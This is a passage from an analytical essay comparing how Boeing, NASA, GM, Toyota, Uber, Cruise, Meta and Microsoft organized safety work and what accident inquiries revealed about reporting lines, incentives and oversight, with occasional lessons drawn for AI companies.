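On January 5, 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug, which covers an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug so that others could repair some rivets. Nobody made the required record of the removal, so no inspector knew to check whether the bolts were back in place.

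The NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to give factory staff enough training, guidance and oversight to follow this process reliably. It also criticized the FAA, whose inspections had not made Boeing fix repeated problems of this kind. The NTSB judged that Boeing's safety management system, which the company had expanded as part of its reforms, was inadequate before the accident.

The failure is good evidence that the 2019 reforms had not made Boeing's factories safe. More than four years after the reorganization, neither the new safety organization nor the board committee had made sure that workers documented a safety-critical job. The repeated problems also make it hard to attribute the missing bolts to one person's mistake.

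The door plug accident was a poor test of the decision to have engineers report to the chief engineer. The mechanics who removed and refitted the plug belonged to production, and the NTSB did not trace the accident to a manager overruling an engineer's warning. The new reporting line might have improved design decisions even while factory work remained poor. A single accident also cannot show whether the old structure would have produced more or fewer such failures. Judging that would require knowing how often workers left similar jobs undocumented before and after 2019, and how often engineers' objections changed a design.

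As part of its response, Boeing announced in 2024 that safety and quality would determine 60% of annual bonuses in its commercial aircraft business, where financial results had previously determined 75%. The loan-officer experiments suggest that a change this large could affect behavior. The effect depends largely on what Boeing counts as safety, since a bonus for fewer reported defects could discourage people from reporting them.

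### Schedules, leaders and regulators

Someone skeptical of reorganizations could explain most of these cases without reference to reporting lines. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board listed schedule pressure, years of tight budgets and a reliance on past success among the causes of the accident. It also warned that an organization's culture can survive reorganizations and the replacement of key people. In the five years before Starliner's crewed flight, the program spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch, and investigators found that this wore people down. In July 2026, according to Lenta.ru's *Отчет о Starliner указал на проблемы Boeing* (2026), NASA's inspector general blamed overconfidence, unrealistic schedules and NASA's limited knowledge of the capsule. The FAA could have stopped the MAX regardless of how Boeing was organized.

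Placement can still matter under these explanations, because an organization's structure partly determines who feels pressure when a launch is late. But if leaders want a launch badly enough, they can overrule even an independently funded engineer or approve the waiver themselves. The Starliner case suggests that separate funding is not enough when an agency's leaders share the program's goal.

Hindsight may also make the funding of NASA's safety staff look more important than it was. NASA flew 87 successful shuttle missions between Challenger and Columbia while its programs were still paying for much of the safety work.

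Some of the criticism of NASA, however, came before the loss of Columbia, so it cannot be due to hindsight. The General Accounting Office objected to the safety offices' funding thirteen years before the accident. A review team warned in 1999 that the shuttle program was using past success to justify greater risks. In 2002 a task force found that NASA had no truly independent safety group that could halt critical work. It proposed a three-key system, in which NASA, the contractor and an independent safety group would each have to approve a launch.

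None of these reviewers predicted that foam would destroy a shuttle, and an independent holder of the third key might well have approved Columbia's launch along with everyone else. The holder might have helped more after the launch by insisting on the photographs, if the role had included the power to intervene during a mission, as the Columbia board wanted.

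## Car makers and self-driving units: inquiries at GM, Toyota, Uber and Cruise

NASA's managers came to see foam strikes on the shuttle as a maintenance problem. Engineers at General Motors (GM) made a similar mistake with an ignition switch, and Toyota had trouble telling safety problems from ordinary quality problems. The later Uber and Cruise cases are closer to the situation of AI companies, because in each a large company owned a unit that tested self-driving cars on public roads.

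### A stall that counted as an inconvenience

In the early 2000s, GM fitted the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move it out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine stalled, the power steering cut out and the airbags stopped working. GM did not recall the cars until 2014, 11 years after the trouble began. By then, the company had linked the switch to more than 50 crashes and at least 13 deaths, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). A GM compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

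GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, and its board hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out what had gone wrong. His team conducted more than 350 interviews and went through 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*.

GM's staff knew early on that the cars could stall. A Cobalt stalled on its test track in 2004 when the driver's knee brushed the key fob. But engineers, safety investigators and lawyers believed that a driver could still steer a stalled car, so they did not consider stalling dangerous. Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* quotes the inquiry's finding that GM treated stalling as a matter of "customer convenience", so it got much less attention. The staff also failed to realize that the airbags would not inflate when the ignition was off.

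Calling the fault an inconvenience also affected how GM weighed the cost of fixing it. In March 2005, GM closed an engineering review of the switch because the possible fixes would take too long and cost too much. According to an email from later that year, a sturdier switch would cost about 90 cents a car. At that price, switches for all 2.6 million cars in the eventual recall would have cost only about $2.3 million.

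Barra said the inquiry found no evidence that any employee traded safety for cost, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*. GM did reject fixes as too expensive, but her statement could still be true because the people who rejected them thought they were weighing cost against convenience.

Part of the work went through two committees that considered changes to cars already in production. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) explains that one of them, the Vehicle and Process Integration Review, brought together engineers from different vehicle systems so that someone would notice if a fault in one part affected another. Still, nobody realized that the fault in the switch affected the airbags.

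Valukas found that the problem passed from one committee to the next without anyone taking responsibility. GM employees used the term "GM nod" for meetings in which everyone agreed to a plan that nobody intended to carry out. Insurance Journal (2014) reports that the product safety team tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company parking lot. An engineer approved a better switch for later cars without giving it a new part number. Investigators never compared the two switches, so they struggled to understand why the later cars did not stall.

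Different people at GM knew about the weak switch, the stalls and the airbags, but for years nobody put these facts together. This resembles what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. A more senior safety head might have helped if her job had included asking what else stops working when a car stalls, but not much if she had also believed that a stalled car was merely annoying.

The consumer group Center for Auto Safety disputes this account of an honest misunderstanding. Its *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re* (2014) says the inquiry left out material showing that GM's top managers considered stalling a safety defect. Its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* adds that stalling had led to over 300 safety recalls, and that the investigators interviewed nobody about GM's choice of the weaker switch in 2001. Valukas was chairman of Jenner & Block, a law firm that worked for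 GM. If the critics are right, GM's problem was more that managers who understood the danger failed to act than that staff misunderstood it.

GM changed its structure before the inquiry was over. In March 2014 it made Jeff Boyer its first vice president for global vehicle safety. He reported to the head of vehicle engineering but also regularly updated Barra and the board. The next month GM started Speak Up for Safety, a program for employees to report hazards. Fifteen people left the company over the switch, and GM disciplined five others.

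GM recalled around 30 million vehicles in 2014, far more than usual, so its staff had evidently become more willing to call a fault a safety problem. But GM was under intense outside scrutiny at the time, as Boeing was when it reorganized its engineers after the 737 MAX crashes, so the recalls might have increased even without a new vice president.

### Safety as part of quality at Toyota

In 2009 and 2010, Toyota faced a wave of complaints about unintended acceleration in its cars. The company recalled more than 10 million vehicles and paid nearly $50 million in fines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota's culture creates blind spots, safety panel reports* (2011). Toyota then appointed seven outsiders, led by a former US transportation secretary, to review how it handled safety. This group, the Toyota North American Quality Advisory Panel, published its findings in *A Road Forward*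 (2011).

According to Futurelab, the panel criticized Toyota for treating safety as a subcomponent of quality. The two overlap, since a well-made brake is also safer, but they can call for different priorities. Suppose Toyota sells 100,000 cars of one model. A rattling door that annoys 5% of owners would bring in 5,000 complaints, while a pedal that sticks in one car in 50,000 would bring in two. A quality department that tries to reduce total complaints will fix the door first. An AI company could make the same mistake if it counted dangerous answers together with dull or inaccurate ones in a single measure of model quality.

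Welsh (2011), in *Toyota quality advisory panel report*, notes that the panel attributed Toyota's confusion of quality with safety partly to its pride in being number one. A company with an excellent quality record could easily assume that its cars must also be safe.

At Toyota, executives in Japan also decided on recalls, although the American staff dealt with the customers and the regulator. The Detroit Bureau reports that the panel thought the company "centered too much control in Japan" and gave its North American managers too little authority over quality and safety problems in their region. This arrangement seems mainly to have made decisions slower and less well informed, though moving them to senior people outside the local sales organization might seem to make them more independent.

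Toyota also had no single senior executive responsible for safety. "When everyone is responsible, no one is accountable," said panel member Brian O'Neill, quoted in Insurance Journal (2011). GM had divided the responsibility among committees, and Toyota had spread it across the whole company. At both companies, no particular person had to decide whether a fault was dangerous.

The reforms Toyota listed included a chief safety technology officer, more time for safety testing during development and more freedom for the North American business to start recalls. The panel credited the company with starting some of these changes before the panel began its work. Four years later, Michigan Public's *Toyota promotes more North Americans* (2015) reported that Americans were moving into some key posts for the first time. These changes to the organization chart don't show how much sooner Toyota would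 now recall a dangerous car.

Toyota commissioned the panel, so its members may have been inclined to blame the crisis on slow communication rather than deliberate concealment. In 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a US criminal investigation and admitted that it had misled consumers about two safety problems. Better communication between Japan and America would not have prevented the deception, since some people knew about the problems and chose to mislead the public.

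### Uber's test cars

In 2018 Uber was developing self-driving cars in a division called the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), which had more than 1,000 employees. On the night of March 18, one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone.

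In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, but it also blamed Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) for assessing risks poorly and supervising its operators poorly. ATG had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager who worked only on safety. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, although he lacked experience in safety management, so he was responsible both for keeping the test cars running and for judging whether they were safe to run.

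ATG had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. About five months before the crash, it gave both jobs to the driver. ATG told the investigators that this let it run more test cars and that a new tablet had made the recording easier. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two people in each car.

This is an example of the problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. ATG could easily count the additional cars, but it had no comparable measure of what it lost when nobody sat next to the driver. A second person could have spotted a hazard and might have stopped the driver from watching television.

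ATG had also switched off the automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car, because Volvo's radar might interfere with ATG's. When ATG's software detected an emergency that required hard braking, it waited one second in case it was a false alarm. It then braked hard only if this could prevent the crash, not just to reduce the force of the impact. The software also did not expect pedestrians to cross outside crosswalks, although ATG's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and its operators had encountered people doing so.

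Most of these choices had a technical reason, but together they made the pedestrian's safety depend almost entirely on one person staying alert through hours of monotonous driving, which people are known to do badly. A safety manager might have noticed this combined effect, but ATG did not have one.

ATG filmed its operators, and between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking its rule against using phones. But supervisors seldom checked the videos unless someone had reported a problem. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

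After the Tempe crash, ATG hired an experienced safety manager to lead a new, separate safety department. It moved the operational safety and training teams from the operations department to the new one, so they no longer depended on the people who developed and tested the cars. It put a second person back in each car, installed cameras that sounded an alert when the driver looked away, and let any employee ask for testing to stop. It also left Volvo's braking system on and rewrote its own software. In a simulation of the crash, the new software started to brake more than four seconds before the point of impact.

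The NTSB thought the organizational changes might bring the most long-term benefit, but there is little evidence for or against this. The simulation tested only the software, not the new department. When ATG resumed testing in December 2018, it drove only a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour, where even a badly run program might have avoided a serious crash. ATG expected to need until 2024 to finish its new safety management system, but Uber sold the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, about three years before then.

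The NTSB describes ATG's organization but does not say whom the unit's head reported to at Uber, who set the unit's budget or what its managers' bonuses depended on. It is therefore unclear whether ATG's managers chose to run more test cars on their own initiative or because Uber's top executives pushed for them.

### What Cruise told its regulators

GM bought the self-driving company Cruise in 2016 and owned about 79% of it by 2023, when Cruise was running driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped briefly. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

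Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise had told the authorities. The firm interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 205,000 documents, and Cruise (2024) filed the resulting report with one of its regulators. It shows that news of the dragging spread quickly inside Cruise. An engineer, Matt Wood, posted it in a company chat at 3:45 the next morning. More than 100 people attended a meeting that discussed it at 6:00, and the senior leaders discussed it at 6:45. Cruise then gave the following information to people outside the company:

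| Who | What Cruise told them on October 3 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Showed the full video over a poor connection and did not mention the dragging | The office asked for no more information |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator | Tried to show the full video, which cut out, and did not mention the dragging; sent the video that afternoon | Cruise left the dragging out of two written reports and included it in the third, on November 3 |
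| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Did not mention the dragging; the two sides disagree about whether the video showed it | Cruise sent the full video on October 13, and the DMV suspended its driverless permits on October 24 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Did not mention the dragging by telephone; the two sides disagree about whether Cruise offered the video | Cruise sent the video on October 19 with a written account that left out the dragging |
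| San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department | Showed the full video several times and confirmed, when asked, that the car had moved with the woman underneath | |
| Journalists | Showed a video that ended before the dragging and said the car had stopped immediately | Cruise described the dragging publicly on October 24 |

Cruise's staff planned to let the video "speak for itself" and then answer questions. They were also preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the original collision. Before the meeting with NHTSA, a senior Cruise lawyer called the dragging the "biggest issue", but nobody mentioned it when the video failed.

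Quinn Emanuel concluded that no person or team had taken charge of telling the regulators everything. Different people went to different meetings, and some first learned about the dragging from the video shown there. Cruise had left its written reports to NHTSA largely to a paralegal, who could decide without review that the second report needed no changes. Dozens of people at Cruise had the facts, whereas at GM nobody had put the facts together.

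According to the inquiry, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked on the afternoon of October 3 whether the company should take its cars off the road until it had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data did not justify this, and Vogt called the accident an extremely rare event. They had some grounds for this view, since it was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in over five million miles. But they were also trying to expand the service, and the head of the DMV was at Cruise's offices that day for a meeting originally arranged to discuss expansion in San Francisco.

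Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership at Cruise and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. The second conclusion warrants caution because in November 2024 Cruise admitted to the US Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) had already argued that Cruise misled the public and that at some point this became intentional.

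The software engineer Dan Luu considers Cruise's behavior normal for a technology company, and probably more open than that of most large ones. This explanation has little to do with reporting lines. If Luu is right, a new safety head would have had to change habits that her colleagues brought from their previous jobs.

Quinn Emanuel recommended a small regulatory team that would report directly to the chief executive, under the board's oversight. It also recommended that a lawyer and either a chief safety officer or a senior engineer approve every accident report. Cruise hired Steve Kenner as its chief safety officer in February 2024. By then much of the senior leadership had left, and the company had cut about a quarter of its staff.

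### GM's distance from Cruise

Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise "largely operates independently of GM". The clearest evidence that this independence did harm is how Cruise prepared its third report to NHTSA. After talking to GM, Cruise's chief lawyer asked to see the first report, which he had not reviewed, and told his staff to mention the dragging in the third. One of his lawyers thought this unnecessary because Cruise was about to describe the dragging in a recall notice. GM pressed again, and Cruise added it.

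GM had good reason to be careful, since NHTSA had fined it $35 million in 2014 for reporting the ignition switch defect too late. Someone with that experience might have improved Cruise's first report as well as its third. But GM pressed for the change around the beginning of November, after the DMV had suspended Cruise and the public knew about the dragging. Insisting on disclosure then took much less courage than it would have the morning after the accident.

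Smith notes that the investigators quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but published nothing about GM's. They didn't name the people at GM who intervened or describe what those people said. Readers therefore can't tell when GM learned of the dragging, or whether it had been pressing Cruise to grow faster. GM had told its investors that Cruise aimed to offer its service "as soon as possible", with safety as "the gating metric", meaning that Cruise would expand only as fast as safety allowed.

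Cruise's independence seems to have deprived it of GM's experience with regulators without making it more cautious. The usual argument for keeping a unit at a distance is that it protects the unit from its parent's commercial pressure, but Cruise had plenty of commercial pressure of its own. Closer control by GM would not have guaranteed safety either, because GM's own engineering organization left the defective ignition switch in use for years.

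After the crash, GM took a larger part in running Cruise, and GM's general counsel, Craig Glidden, became Cruise's president and chief administrative officer. In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion, and move the technical work into its own driver-assistance program. It cited the cost, the time required and growing competition. The crash probably contributed by keeping Cruise's driverless taxis off the road for months. GM's control of the budget let it close the business even though Cruise ran itself, but GM apparently had little say in whether the cars should keep driving on October 3, 2023.

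### The four cases compared

The inquiries reveal more about who made decisions than about who paid for safety work or what managers' bonuses depended on.

| Case | Who decided on safety | Who controlled the safety budget | Known targets and measures | Who commissioned the inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM's ignition switch | Several committees, with no clear owner | Unclear | Cost of each fix; bonus targets unclear | GM |
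| Toyota | Executives in Japan, with no single head of safety | Unclear | Safety counted as part of quality; bonus targets unclear | Toyota |
| Uber's ATG | The head of operations | Not stated | More test cars; bonus targets not stated | NTSB, an independent federal agency |
| Cruise | Cruise's chief executive and chief operating officer | Not stated | Expansion, with safety as a limit; bonus targets not stated | Cruise and GM |

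None of these companies gave the final say on whether something was dangerous to a senior person with no responsibility for sales, cost or expansion. This is some evidence for having such a person, but all four cases are failures, and nobody has counted how many car makers or self-driving companies also lacked one and avoided a disaster.

The companies that commissioned three of the inquiries also influenced what investigators looked at. Quinn Emanuel's task did not include the safety of Cruise's cars or its safety processes, and the engineering firm that examined the crash excluded safety culture. Neither could therefore say whether Cruise had enough safety staff or whether managers listened to them. Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators, and several people who had lost their jobs did not talk to its investigators. Welch (2024) reported in *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise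 robotaxi debacle* that GM, one of Quinn Emanuel's two clients, blamed poor leadership and hoped that admitting this would help get its cars back on the roads. It was easier for GM to blame Cruise's executives, many of whom had already left, than to examine its own oversight of them.

The NTSB had no such client and was the most willing to criticize how a company had organized its safety work. But it concentrated on ATG and the government agencies that should have supervised the tests. To find out how a parent company affects its unit's safety decisions, investigators would need the parent's budget discussions, the targets it set for the unit's managers, and the messages between parent and unit in the weeks before an accident. Neither the Uber nor the Cruise inquiry published these.

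## Software firms: documents, official reviews and staff interviews

The Uber and Cruise inquiries published little about managers' targets. Leaked and court-released documents from Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) contain much more about them. One of the documents is a memo in which an employee recorded why the chief executive would not approve a safety proposal. An official review of Microsoft describes how the company reorganized its security work after a failure, and staff at many companies describe their own work in interviews.

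### Engagement points at Facebook

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told product managers to help people interact more with friends and family instead of finding relevant content. The company measured success with a score called "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article, describes the point system from internal documents. A like earned a post 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to how well the people knew each other.

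Before those adjustments, a holiday photo with 100 likes and 2 significant comments would earn 160 points. A post that insulted a political party and attracted 20 likes and 20 angry comments would earn 620. The News Feed, Facebook's main page, favored posts likely to score well.

Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being and predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook, which they did. But comments, likes and reshares had been falling during 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually leave. The new score slowed the fall in comments.

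Facebook's own researchers soon noticed side effects of the new ranking. They found that false, toxic and violent content was unusually common among reshared posts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. The party may have been shifting blame, but the researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India.

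Facebook had an integrity team to deal with such problems, and its data scientists had the access they needed to study the ranking system, find the part that did harm and test a fix. They focused on a boost for posts that were likely to draw shares or comments as they passed down a long chain of reshares. Early tests showed that reducing the boost for health and civic posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

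In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. According to her memo, he was open to testing it but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact," referring to the engagement score.

Zuckerberg's condition limits how much a safety measure can lower engagement, however much the measure helps. Suppose a fix would lower the engagement score by 1%, and Facebook considers that a material loss. Under the condition, the company would reject the fix whether it removed 5% of the false posts or 80%.

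A better reporting line would not have helped much, since Stepanov presented the proposal to the chief executive herself and no manager had softened it first. Her team lacked only the authority to make the change.

In August 2021, after much public criticism, Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. A vice president, Lars Backstrom, said the company had concluded that, for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits.

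In an interview quoted by Fortune (2021), Monika Bickert, who ran global policy management at Facebook, denied that the company put engagement before safety or had done so in the past. Some evidence supports her claim, since Facebook had accepted a fall in time spent and approved the fix for health and civic posts. But the same article concludes that the company often abandoned such efforts when they conflicted with growth. A case study in the Shorenstein Center's *Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative (DIGI)* describes considerable support for integrity work inside the company, which suggests that the resistance came mainly from the top.

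Frances Haugen, the former employee who leaked the documents, chose what to copy, and reporters chose what to quote. Neither would have been interested in a memo about a safety fix that everyone quickly approved. The leak is therefore good evidence that Zuckerberg set this condition in 2020, but poor evidence of how often the company chose engagement over safety.

### Content rules and lobbying

At Facebook, Bickert's content policy team wrote the rules on what people could post. It reported to Joel Kaplan, the head of global public policy, whose department also lobbied governments. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at the company, argued publicly in 2020 that a single policy organization should not be responsible for both the platform's rules and keeping governments happy.

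Suppose a rule against false election claims would remove far more posts by the governing party than by the opposition. The staff who wrote the rule might think it was working properly, while the company's lobbyists would worry about angering people who could pass laws against it. If both groups report to the same executive, that executive can settle the conflict before anyone more senior hears of it.

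Some evidence suggests that political concerns reached people who worked on safety. Hagey and Horwitz report that Kaplan attended a June 2018 meeting where senior Republicans complained about the new ranking. In *Four times Facebook ignored its own research showing its platforms spread hate*, Beecham and Carter (2021) say that Facebook sidelined proposals partly to avoid accusations of bias against conservatives. In one case, executives largely rejected researchers' plan to improve the automatic removal of hateful posts about vulnerable groups. Beecham and Carter wrote for Media Matters, a progressive advocacy group, and relied on news reports about the leaked documents.

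Facebook answered that its big decisions drew on many teams with different expertise, and denied that one person had undue influence. People who write rules for dozens of countries do need to understand those countries' laws and politics. Separating the two departments would have sent their disputes to Zuckerberg, who might have worried about the same politicians. But he would have heard the content team's case from someone who did not also have to protect the company's relations with governments. The same argument applies to Google's decision in 2026 to put some AI safety staff in its global affairs department.

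### The break reminder that stayed off

In August 2026 Meta went on trial in Oakland, California, in a case brought by four states. They accused it of designing Instagram and Facebook in ways that encouraged compulsive use by children, and of misleading the public about the harm. George Volichenko, a data scientist who had worked on Instagram's mental well-being team in 2022 and early 2023, gave the most useful testimony about teams' place in the company.

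Volichenko measured how many teenagers used "Take a Break", a reminder to pause for ten minutes after a long session. Stanciuc (2026), in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*, reports his estimate that only about two in every 1,000 teenage users took up such features. Teenagers had to turn the reminder on themselves. Someone proposed turning it on by default, but the company refused because the change would probably hurt Instagram's core metrics.

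Turning the reminder on by default could have made a large difference. Even if 90% of teenagers had turned it off, 100 in every 1,000 would have kept it, fifty times as many as before. A reminder that works makes people close the app, so the fall in engagement would have been a sign of success. A company that accepts only reminders that don't reduce use will tend to end up with ineffective ones.

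Volichenko also told the jury that managers were afraid of the change because, if the numbers fell sharply, several levels of leadership would each have to report the drop to their own superiors and explain it. Under such a system, a manager who expects an unpleasant conversation with her boss can decide against the feature without anyone ordering her to put engagement before safety, and so can the manager below her.

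Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified more broadly that Meta consistently put profits before safety (Ortutay, 2026, *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach*). He also blamed Zuckerberg for the company's culture (Claims Journal, 2026, *Zuckerberg Encouraged Growth Over Child Safety, Ex-Meta Executive Testifies at Trial*). These general judgments are harder to check than Volichenko's account of one decision. Meta rejected the states' claims, and Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, defended its record on child safety in court (PBS, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

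A company can also limit what its safety staff can find out, and therefore which harms they can report. Court documents described in Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* show that Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study how social media affected teenagers' health. In written answers to the US Senate, a former Meta researcher, Sattizahn (2025), said that he and his colleagues had tried to launch research-based protections for young people in virtual reality. He said he knew of no effective protections that Meta had paid for. Meta had pointed to its parental controls and its default settings for teenagers.

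Meta settled with more than 50 attorneys general less than ten days after the trial began, so the jury never ruled on any of this. The company agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion but admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The states' lawyers also chose their witnesses to win the case, so the testimony is no more representative than the leak.

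The settlement, which the California Attorney General announced as subject to court approval, would limit minors' daily time on the apps and block notifications at night and during school. Managers like those Volichenko described could then attribute a fall in use to a legal requirement, and none of them would have to take responsibility for proposing the limits.

OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reports that Meta would also have to bring in an independent auditor with "expansive access to information and resources" and the right to talk to the attorneys general. Because the auditor could report to someone outside the company, it would be more independent than an internal safety team. The results from Gujarat suggest that how frank the auditor is will also depend on who chooses and pays the auditor, and on whether anyone repeats some of the measurements.

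### Microsoft's stolen key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of US officials and others who used Microsoft's online service. They had a signing key from 2016 that let them create digital passes, which Microsoft's systems accepted as proof of identity for both personal and business accounts. According to Global Relay's *CSRB says Microsoft security culture ‘inadequate’ after US government systems breached*, the State Department, one of the victims, discovered the intrusion and told Microsoft. The hackers got into 22 organizations and targeted hundreds of people, including the US commerce secretary.

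The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body that investigated major cyberattacks, published its findings on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange hack in April 2024. The board examined strategic as well as operational decisions, according to CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report on Summer 2023 Microsoft Online Exchange Incident*. It concluded that the intrusion was preventable, that Microsoft had made a "cascade" of avoidable errors and that the company's security culture was inadequate (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*). The board also said that Microsoft's practices had "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management" (Claims Journal, 2024).

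One of the errors resembles the conflict between speed and safety in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Microsoft replaced these keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after the process contributed to a large outage. Customers notice an outage within minutes and complain, while a key that is two years too old goes unnoticed until someone steals it.

Like the accident inquiries, this review may be biased by hindsight. However, the board found that other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked, which makes it less likely that the board was simply criticizing normal practice. The comparison does not show that a different reporting line would have kept the key safe.

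### Security officers inside product groups

Microsoft began its Secure Future Initiative a few months before the review came out and expanded it afterwards. The company appointed 13 deputy chief information security officers in its product groups. GeekWire reports that they answer to Microsoft's central security chief, Igor Tsyganskiy, rather than to the heads of those groups. Senior executives review progress on security every week, and the board gets an update every quarter.

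Microsoft also made security part of every employee's annual review and linked senior leaders' pay directly to security performance, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*.

A deputy who works in a product group should hear about a risky design early, and the group's head cannot dismiss her for objecting to it. Microsoft tried in this way to combine the access of an embedded team with the independence of a separate one. The deputy's authority still depends on whether Tsyganskiy supports her when an objection would delay an important product, and on whether she can pay for her own tests.

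Microsoft's progress reports contain many figures about its efforts. By April 2025 it had devoted the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months to 28 objectives, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025). Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) describes steady progress in every area and a nine-point improvement in its engineers' attitudes to security since early 2024. In *Securing our future* (2026), Microsoft reported that more than 99% of full-time employees had completed mandatory training. It also said that it holds people accountable through its deputy security chiefs and a central list of risks.

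These figures, like Boeing's mandatory safety training for executives, mostly reflect effort and opinions rather than results, and Microsoft chose which ones to publish. The most encouraging sign may be that the deputies were still in place more than two years after the review, since Woods found that safety organizations often lose influence as people forget the last failure.

The new structure has not prevented serious incidents. In July 2025 hackers broke into many organizations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, after the company's first patch did not fully fix them. The flaws affected copies of SharePoint that customers ran on their own servers, so the case is weak evidence about the online services that hackers attacked in 2023. Microsoft is also such an attractive target that it would suffer some attacks under any structure.

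Better evidence would include how long serious flaws stay open, how often a deputy has delayed a product, and how often Microsoft notices an intrusion before a customer does. Even if these figures improved, it would be hard to credit the deputies in particular, because Microsoft changed its reporting lines, pay, training and engineering at about the same time.

### Staff who had to persuade

Many of the people who worked on AI ethics around 2020 had no official post for it, unlike the deputies at Microsoft. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organizations in late 2019, most of them in the United States. The interviewees worked on problems such as biased algorithms, and their jobs ranged from engineering to law and marketing. Eleven did this work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone.

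Most interviewees said their companies acted only under outside pressure, such as bad publicity or the threat of it. Some staff won arguments by asking what would happen if the news organization ProPublica found out about a problem. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model that was about to go into use. Most interviewees also found it hard to show the value of their work, because their companies measured things like clicks, new users and revenue.

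In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) found much the same in 25 interviews, mainly with current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Product teams were usually friendly and said they wanted to help, but ethics staff could rarely require them to do anything. Ethics staff had to find allies, learn who was influential in each team and avoid asking engineers for too much time. One interviewee seldom used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product.

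That tactic works when a fault also makes the product worse for its users, but it is less useful when a product pleases its users and harms someone else. Similarly, Toyota's quality measures could give too little weight to a rare but dangerous defect.

Ali and colleagues also provide some of the evidence on budgets that the statistical studies lacked. Ethics staff sometimes had to ask product teams to pay for new data or a fairness test out of their project budgets. Product managers decided whether there was time for a review and resisted recommendations that could delay a launch. Teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when major changes were expensive.

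One interviewee had interned at a company that depended on user engagement. His job was to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful content alone than by slowing its spread. He didn't see anyone find such evidence while he was there. A team that has to prove in advance that safety measures will save money will lose most arguments about rare harms, even if it is right.

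Frequent reorganizations made persuasion harder. One intern had three bosses in three months. Employees who rely on personal relationships have to start again when their contacts move, but a formal right to review every launch could survive a change of managers. A few interviewees described formal reviews, in which every product had an early impact assessment and sensitive ones needed a committee's approval. They generally liked this system.

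Some people also feared for their careers. One man left a company where he had started the ethics work because he expected to discover a serious problem just before a launch. He thought he would then have to become a whistleblower without any protection.

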